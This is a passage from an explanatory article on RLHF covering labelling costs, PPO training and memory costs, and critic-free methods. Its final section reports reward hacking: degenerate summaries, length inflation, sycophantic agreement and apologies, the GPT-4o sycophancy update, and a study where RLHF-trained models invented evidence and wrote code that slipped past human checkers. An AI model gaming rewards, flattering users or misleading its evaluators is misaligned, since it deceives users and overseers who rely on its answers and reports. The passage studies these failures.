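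They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters figures. Surge and Scale alone made about $1.9 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would imply that the entire industry made only about $21 million in 2023. Mercor's $99 million increase could also explain little of the rise.

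Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example in two case studies. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. Those examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000. Zhu and Kang point out that human data would cost more than computing even at $10 per example.

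A guess of $100 is reasonable for work like Katya's first project but too high for comparisons. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. Human data would therefore still be the larger expense at Lambert's prices, but at $0.67 per example it would be much the smaller expense for MiniMax-M1. The case studies don't show that anyone paid people to label these examples, so the calculation only gives what that labelling would have cost.

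Lambert reached the opposite conclusion about developers' own budgets, writing in January 2025 that all of post-training, including data, was still far cheaper than pretraining. The claim that people cost more than computing is better supported for fine-tuning small existing models. Raghavendra and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, partly because the cost of computing at that size was negligible compared with the cost of annotation. Zhu and Kang's totals can't show whether the claim holds for RLHF on the largest models, because they don't separate out the cost of either preference labels or the computing used for RLHF.

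### Getting by with fewer human labels

Companies can collect some preference data for free by having a chatbot show users two answers and ask which is better, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a response. This feedback is up to date because it concerns current models' answers, but it is noisy because users have no instructions and the two answers may be nearly identical. Companies differ in whether they train on it or use it only to monitor quality.

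A developer with a fixed budget can also get more from it by choosing how to divide it between example answers and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues tested different splits in over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments with up to 20,000 examples each. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only example answers worked best. With more, shifting most of the budget to comparisons usually helped. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them example answers did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters of them example answers. The experiments used DPO, which learns from comparisons without a reward model, so the best split for classic RLHF could be different.

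The largest reported savings come from asking people only about the pairs that a language model is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, call this targeted human feedback. Their method works as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then sort the pairs by how far its scores support each label. If GPT-4o preferred summary A and the reward model also scores A well above B, the label is probably right. If the reward model scores B higher despite having trained on the opposite label, that label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.
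3. The method reverses the labels in the most extreme conflicts automatically. People judge pairs from the doubtful region next to them.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times so that the more numerous AI labels do not drown them out, together with the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats.

To save more labels, the researchers ran the cycle on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest. On a dataset of assistant conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For the conversations, each human label on a carefully chosen pair improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a random pair, and for the summaries, 5.3 times as much.

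Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on the different sets of labels. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged how often each policy's responses beat those of the supervised model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
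| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than a complete set of human ones, but the study collected no new human labels. Its "human" answers came from the existing datasets, which the researchers had first cleaned. They trained a reward model on the full set and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, 25% of them for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. This was reasonable, since policies trained on the cleaned labels did better, but it also removed many of the judgments that are hardest for a reward model to predict, so it probably made high accuracy easier to reach. Real labelers would disagree more, and a developer starting from nothing could not clean their answers this way, because the cleaning requires all the human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

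If the savings did carry over, 7,000 human labels would replace 100,000. At $5 to $20 each, they would cost $35,000 to $140,000 instead of $500,000 to $2 million. The price per label would probably be higher than usual, because the method sends people the difficult pairs. Each cycle also has to wait for their answers, so Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the labelling into only about two batches. The developer would still need to repeat the process with new responses once the policy had changed enough to make the old ones outdated.

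## How the policy is trained against the reward, and what the computing costs

Once a developer has a reward model, they can train the policy on hundreds of thousands of responses without anyone reading them. The expense at this stage is computing. The standard algorithm uses most of it to generate the responses and to train two networks at once, the policy and a second one called the critic.

### The objective, token by token

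Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token.

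Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If the policy gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × ln(5), or about 0.03. If the policy writes a token that it considers less likely than the reference policy does, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus. The bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average, because KL divergence is never negative.

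The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a PPO run with a β of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. That run used a different reward model, so its penalty for drift was not necessarily twenty times weaker relative to the reward.

InstructGPT's objective had a third term, which added ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit the drop in performance that reinforcement learning had caused on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They also tried a larger β, but this cut the reward significantly, and performance on two of the tests never fully recovered.

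### One step of PPO

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, *Efficient RLHF*, 2023) and learns to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn.

The critic estimates the score the policy usually gets on a post, and the algorithm compares each summary's score with that estimate. A score of 1.5 is better than expected if the policy usually gets 0.5 on that post, and worse than expected if it usually gets 2.5.

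A step of InstructGPT's training went as follows:

1. **Sampling.** The policy wrote 512 responses to customers' prompts.
2. **Scoring.** The reward model gave each finished response one number.
3. **Penalising drift.** The policy and the reference policy each computed the probability of every token, and the algorithm subtracted the KL penalty token by token.
4. **Estimating advantages.** A token's advantage measures how much better the response turned out than the critic had predicted at that point. In the simplest version, if the critic predicts 0.8 halfway through a summary and the rest of it earns 1.5, the advantage there is 0.7. PPO usually blends this figure with the changes between the critic's successive predictions. The blend is less noisy but relies more on the critic being right.
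5. **Updating.** The algorithm made tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It also adjusted the critic to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that the responses actually earned.

PPO limits how far one step can move the policy. With InstructGPT's clip ratio of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.20 when it was generated brings no further gain once its probability rises above 0.24 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.16 if its advantage is negative. The limit is needed because the policy changes during a step, while the responses all come from the policy as it was at the start. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each one. The limit resets at every step, whereas the KL penalty applies to the total distance from the reference policy.

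The whole run used 256,000 responses over 500 steps. It had only about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new response each time.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies every response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

best probability = reference probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

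Z is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that, for any policy, the objective equals β × ln(Z) minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the one in the formula. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two policies match, so no policy can do better than the one in the formula.

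Suppose the reference policy can write only three summaries of the beach post. It writes a summary that leaves out the first date 60% of the time, one that mentions it 30% of the time, and one that also mentions his nerves 10% of the time. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. They add up to 2.15, and dividing by that total gives 28%, 38% and 34%. Smaller values of β favour the highest-scoring summary more strongly:

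| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first date (reward 0) | 60% | 28% | 7% | about 0% |
| Mentions the first date (reward 1) | 30% | 38% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Also mentions his nerves (reward 2) | 10% | 34% | 66% | 99.99% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

The best policy under the objective can often write responses that the reference policy writes very rarely, though never ones that the reference policy could not write at all. With β at 0.02, a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times needs only 0.28 more reward than the usual response to become equally common, since 0.02 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.28. If the reward model overrates a rare piece of nonsense by that much, the best policy will often write it, so the penalty alone can't rule out over-optimisation.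 Actual training may stop well short of this policy.

A developer can't calculate the best policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 possible texts of 48 tokens, the length limit for the Reddit summaries. PPO moves toward the best policy by sampling a few responses at a time. DPO rearranges the same formula so that the policy can be trained directly on comparisons.

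### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy at all. Simply keeping the highest-scoring of n responses shifts the distribution of responses too, by an amount that follows from n alone:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from comparing how often the method and the reference policy produce each response. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, keeping the best of n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). With n at 64, the highest-scoring responses become up to 64 times as common, and average ones almost never appear. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of this factor over the responses the method keeps.

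The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for 4 responses, 1.84 for 16, and about 3.2 for 64. It assumes that scores don't tie. If the policy often writes the same response twice, the real divergence is smaller.

The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so large shifts require very many responses. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.7 nats, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. The developer also has to generate n new responses for every answer it serves. After 4,000 answers, best-of-64 has generated as many responses as InstructGPT's entire PPO run, although PPO also needed computation for the updates. The method therefore suits experiments and small numbers of important answers better than a chatbot with millions of users.

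### What has to fit in memory

PPO needs much more memory than supervised fine-tuning because it trains two models while keeping two frozen models in memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives a figure of about 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which covers its weights, a higher-precision copy of them, the gradients, and the running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. If all four models are the same size, the total is about 18 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 40 bytes per parameter.

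For a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO needs 280 GB of memory, compared with 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning. PPO would need at least four graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each, and fine-tuning two. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the model stores while processing text. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that PPO needs about 220 GB for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly half of it for activations, and that this is more than three times what supervised fine-tuning needs. The exact ratio depends on the software and numerical precision.

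Developers can reduce these totals considerably. Santacroce and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and needed 68 GB. They then built all four models from one shared set of weights, with separate LoRA matrices for the policy and the critic. This freed enough memory to process four responses at a time instead of one, and the time per response fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. Quality did not drop with the Llama model, but with a 1.3-billion-parameter model the shared version did worse on average than ordinary LoRA.

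The critic, like the reward model, can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT trained its 175-billion-parameter policy with a critic of 6 billion parameters, the same size as its reward model. Srivastava and Aggarwal calculate that this arrangement needs about 3,620 GB of memory, only 15% more than the 3,150 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the same policy. Four models of 175 billion parameters would need 7,000 GB. *SPPO* (2026) also uses a smaller critic for reasoning, with 1.5 billion parameters to the policy's 7 billion.

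### Where the time goes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, timed each part of a PPO run on mathematics problems. The policy and the critic each had 4 billion parameters, and each step used 1,024 responses of up to 5,120 tokens.

| Part of the step | Median seconds | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | 181 | 31% |
| Updating the policy | 160 | 27% |
| Updating the critic | 151 | 26% |
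| Computing the policy's token probabilities | 43 | 7% |
| Computing the critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Other | 6 | 1% |
| Whole step | 582 | |

The critic took 189 seconds in all, slightly more than writing the responses. But this run was not RLHF. It had no reward model because a program checked the answers, and no reference policy because there was no KL penalty. In RLHF, both models would have to process every response. If they were as large as the policy, each would probably add about 40 seconds, judging by the similar passes in the table. The step would then take about 660 seconds, with 27% of it spent on writing responses.

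Writing the responses takes a larger share of the time in most other recent measurements. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model with response lengths copied from real user traffic, and 58% when the researchers lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning. *TAILROLL* (2026), where responses could run to 16,000 tokens, reports 62%, or 1,946 of 3,135 seconds. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% for two kinds of reasoning training.

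Generating responses is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to reload the model's weights from memory for each token. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. Updates are more efficient because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but in the simplest setup, the policy can't update until the longest response in the batch is complete.

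Speculative decoding speeds up training by having a faster model draft several tokens, which the policy then checks together. In the experiments, it made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, with no visible effect on accuracy. Whole training steps became only about 1.4 times as fast, because the method doesn't speed up the weight updates.

These studies mostly concern reasoning, and RLHF responses can be far shorter. The PPO run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* did use a separate reward model, with 8 billion parameters. It ran for about 420 steps of 256 responses each, with prompts of up to 512 tokens and responses of up to 256. That is at most 83 million tokens, about a fourteenth of the 1.2 billion that Li and colleagues' run processed in 300 steps.

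### How much of the bill is the reward model?

Ouyang and colleagues' figure of 60 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning doesn't include training the reward model, which must have taken little compute. They trained this 6-billion-parameter model in a single pass over 33,207 prompts, with at most nine responses to each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, a common approximation that Li and colleagues also use. Even if every prompt had nine responses and every text filled the model's 2,000-token limit, training the reward model would have taken only about 0.25 petaflop/s-days, or 0.4% of the figure for reinforcement learning.

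The 60 petaflop/s-days also include the updates on pretraining text, which used eight times as many examples as there were PPO responses. If those examples also filled the 2,000-token limit, they would account for about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. PPO itself would then have used roughly 10, or twice as much compute as supervised fine-tuning instead of twelve times as much. This is only an estimate, since Ouyang and colleagues don't report the two parts separately.

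Reward models that write out their reasoning take much more computing. *IRPM* (2026) compares two generative reward models used to train policies on the same data. One judges responses in pairs, and the other, the study's own method, scores them individually.

| Generative reward model | Training the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pairs | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
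| Scores individually | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

The second reward model took longer to train than the policy did. During reinforcement learning it also needed eight GPUs of its own, the same number used to train the policy. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model was the fastest of those tested. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a 30-billion-parameter reward model scores the responses of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward model therefore accounts for a small part of the computing in classic RLHF, but not in some newer versions.

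### Training without a critic

Many developers now leave out the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead sample several responses to the same prompt from the policy and compare each response's score with the group's. If four summaries score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, and GRPO's advantages start out as −2, −1, 0 and 3. RLOO compares each response with the average of the other three, so the summary that scored 6 gets an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

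GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Three summaries that score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 have the same advantages as three that score 0, 1 and 2. This lets the policy keep learning when a reward model's scores are close together, but it gives full weight to differences that may be noise.

Removing the critic saves close to half of a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on practical reinforcement learning. Srivastava and Aggarwal put GRPO's memory use at 20 bytes per parameter, or 140 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, which covers one trained model and one frozen one. RLHF needs two frozen models, a reference policy and a reward model, so the total is 22 bytes per parameter, or 154 GB, if all three models are the same size. In Li and colleagues' run, removing the critic would have saved up to 189 of the 582 seconds per step.

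Methods without a critic give less precise feedback. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) points out that a critic can give each token its own advantage, while these methods give every token in a response the same one. If a summary of the beach post scores well because it mentions the first date, the superfluous "Thanks!" at the end gets just as much credit.

Using groups can also require generating more responses, though not always. A developer can keep the total the same by using fewer prompts, and Li and colleagues' PPO run already used eight responses per prompt. But if all the responses in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and generates more. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that DAPO generated three times as many responses per step as GRPO and took 1.83 times as long. The study's own method,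 which tries a few responses per prompt before deciding how to allocate the rest, generated 1.5 times as many as GRPO and took 1.21 times as long. Ties are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong but rare when a reward model gives continuous scores, so open-ended training has less need for the extra responses.

Hwang and Kim instead reduce the computation needed for the updates. The policy still writes each response in full, but their method trains on only the beginning, up to a randomly chosen point. Later tokens get more weight because they are used less often, so a token with a 25% chance of being included gets four times the weight. On average, the update is the same as one from the whole response, but it is noisier. They report similar accuracy with much less computation and memory, mainly on mathematics.

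Li and colleagues argue for keeping the critic. They attribute its reputation for instability to overly large and noisy policy updates. They also found that a well-trained critic could be frozen and reused to supply the reward, which cut a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281. Preparing that critic took 939 GPU-hours, and it would take about nine runs to save that many if the critic were the only benefit, but the same work also produced the starting policy. The critic learned from a program that checked answers, and open-ended tasks have no such program.

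### Is the training cost high?

Computing is a real obstacle to RLHF for someone with a few GPUs and an existing model. Full PPO takes two to three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, and the policy has to generate its own training data during training. RLHF still takes much less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the same requirements, often with much longer responses, so computing is not a reason to prefer it to RLHF.

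Computing may also cost less than the human labels. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the Reddit summariser's 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning would cost about $15,000. The project's 64,832 human comparisons would cost about $43,000 at $0.67 each, the lowest published estimate, or about $324,000 at $5 each.

The cost of a single successful run can understate the cost of training, however, because PPO is hard to get right. Li and colleagues used 74 runs to study what makes training stable. On one of Santacroce and colleagues' datasets, their standard PPO models learned to repeat their answers despite several attempts to prevent it. A team that has to retrain several times also pays for the failed runs, and it needs people who can recognize a failure by reading the responses, since the reward can rise even when a run has failed.

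## What reward hacking looks like in open-ended text

Having people read the outputs is the surest way to check whether a rising reward reflects better writing. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries and found that light optimisation improved them, but under heavy optimisation higher rewards went with worse summaries. They controlled the degree of optimisation with β, the weight on the KL penalty. Lowering β let the policy drift further from the supervised model.

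The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Best-of-64 sampling reaches about 3.2 nats. Over a 48-token summary, 250 nats is about 5.2 per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model.

The human-written summary of one post describes a 28-year-old in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then says that this is harming his progress "both personally and academically", and includes a swear word and a plea for a change of "policy". Its summaries of other posts use similar wording, with a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair and an employee who "stubbornly postponees" a replacement. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each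 post, but each reads like an exaggerated checklist for summarising a request for advice, with a person, a problem, its consequences and a plea for help.

This can happen with a hand-written measure too. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured the same rise and fall systematically.

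Heavy use of a reward model doesn't always end this way. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of Reddit summaries, using about a million responses. Ordinary RLOO raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.3% to 75.3%. But an average can hide failures on particular prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (2026) reports that checking individual responses revealed reward hacking that checkpoint averages had missed in 3 of 12 settings.

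### Longer answers

Most reward hacking is less obvious than the gymnastics summary. A policy can score higher just by writing more, and the result may look like an improvement.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. If 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1 both before and after training, a policy that switches from short answers to long ones gains a full point of reward without its answers improving at either length. The method would attribute the whole gain to length.

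The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack has technical answers ranked by users' upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
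| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over supervised model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Stack is a partial exception, perhaps because its supervised answers were already close to the length limit.

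Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, with the highest reward at a target length. The resulting policies won about as often as those trained with a real reward model. Length alone doesn't explain these wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced longer answers on average than the length-trained policy, but they did much worse. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

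In this test, OpenAI models simulated human judges, and the researchers warn that these simulated judges may themselves be biased towards length. A longer answer can also be more informative, so extra length is hacking only when it adds nothing of value.

A single comparison often doesn't show which feature of the preferred answer mattered. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, a user asks whether the model knows who South Africa's president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and advises checking a recent source. The labeler chose the second, which is correct, longer and more cautious. A reward model could reduce its loss by learning any of these three features, and length is the easiest to detect.

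Singhal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Labels in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT). When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

The effect was still visible in 2026. In Huang and colleagues' dialogue experiments, standard methods made answers 15–21% longer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 31–47% longer for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. RLOO raised the Qwen model's win rate by 10.2 points, or 6.4 after correcting for length, so length accounted for over a third of the apparent improvement. That is a much smaller share than on WebGPT, though the two studies measured it differently.

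### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often apologised for correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

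To find out whether human labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression then used these descriptions to predict which response the labeler chose. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

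With other features equal, labelers were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Labelers also favored truthful responses, so the data encouraged both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that may reflect detail rather than agreement, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic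 answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong, each picked by another reward model from 4,096 attempts.

Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did feedback biased towards the user's views. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

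Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But Yao and colleagues found two types of sycophancy with different origins, and "further training" includes supervised fine-tuning, so these results don't show that RLHF alone causes sycophancy.

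An apology is no longer a reliable sign that a model has withdrawn its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that models apologised in 22.5% of responses to mild challenges and 42.4% of responses to strong ones, but the rate at which they revised their claims did not rise to match. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its original claim more than 85% of the time, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 more often conceded. A test that counted apologies as concessions would therefore overstate how often some models abandon their answers.

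### Convincing people of wrong answers

Sycophancy depends on information about what the user believes. A policy can also gain approval by making a wrong answer look right to someone with no opinion on the matter.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed the two simplest available tests. This reward imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

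People then had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program to judge whether the answers were correct. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
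| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, people did worse after RLHF than they would have by tossing a coin. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison covers the same questions.

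The judges' comments suggest that the reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments on false premises. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for. Its incorrect programs could still pass all the tests the judges wrote.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward was also a deliberately weak check rather than a model trained on comparisons. The study therefore shows what can happen when people judge difficult work in a hurry, but not how often it happens with ordinary chatbot questions.

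A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), also covers evaluators other than human judges, such as a language model that grades against a rubric. It lists concealed errors and manipulation of the judge among the ways to exploit an evaluator.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

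The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model were specifically for sycophancy.

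OpenAI's explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because the update combined several changes and the company published no experiment that removed only the ratings. Still, user ratings have a weakness that paid comparisons lack, because the person giving the thumbs-up is the one being agreed with. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the people comparing answers to a misconception had not stated it themselves. Users also rate an answer by how it feels at the time, possibly well before they discover that the advice was bad.

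### Apologies, openings and goblins

Reward models can also favour a particular phrase. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, over-optimised early chat models hedged and apologised too much, and often used stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

Huang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until the reinforcement learning run collapsed. They don't explain how the reward model learned this. One possible source is good refusals in the training data, since polite refusals of harmful requests often include an apology. This single case doesn't show how common such collapses are.

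A policy can also overuse a phrase without failing so dramatically. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a policy trained on single replies often began them with "Okay". The researchers then tried whole conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four replies from the policy. The policy used the same patterns as before, and the reward model remained easy to exploit, even though it could see the earlier replies and might have penalised the repetition.

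OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them.

Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other responses. But as goblins became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. Some responses full of goblins also ended up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit in later models. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward in March 2026,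 but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained this reward on human comparisons, so the goblins may not strictly be a case of RLHF. But they show how a small preference in a reward can spread well beyond the prompts it was meant for.

### Errors of the reward model and errors of people

These cases arise either because the reward model fails to predict what people prefer, or because it predicts their preferences correctly but the people have made a mistake. Wen and colleagues separate the two causes by distinguishing the reward used in training, the rating people give under time limits, and the true quality of the answer.

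A developer can tell whether the reward model or the labelers' judgment is at fault by showing the trained policy's responses to the same kind of labelers who provided the training comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highest, so the reward model was wrong, and comparisons of those summaries would have supplied the missing information. Wen and colleagues' judges approved more of the answers after RLHF, although the answers were no more accurate. Training a reward model on more judgments made under the same three-minute limit would have reproduced the judges' mistakes.

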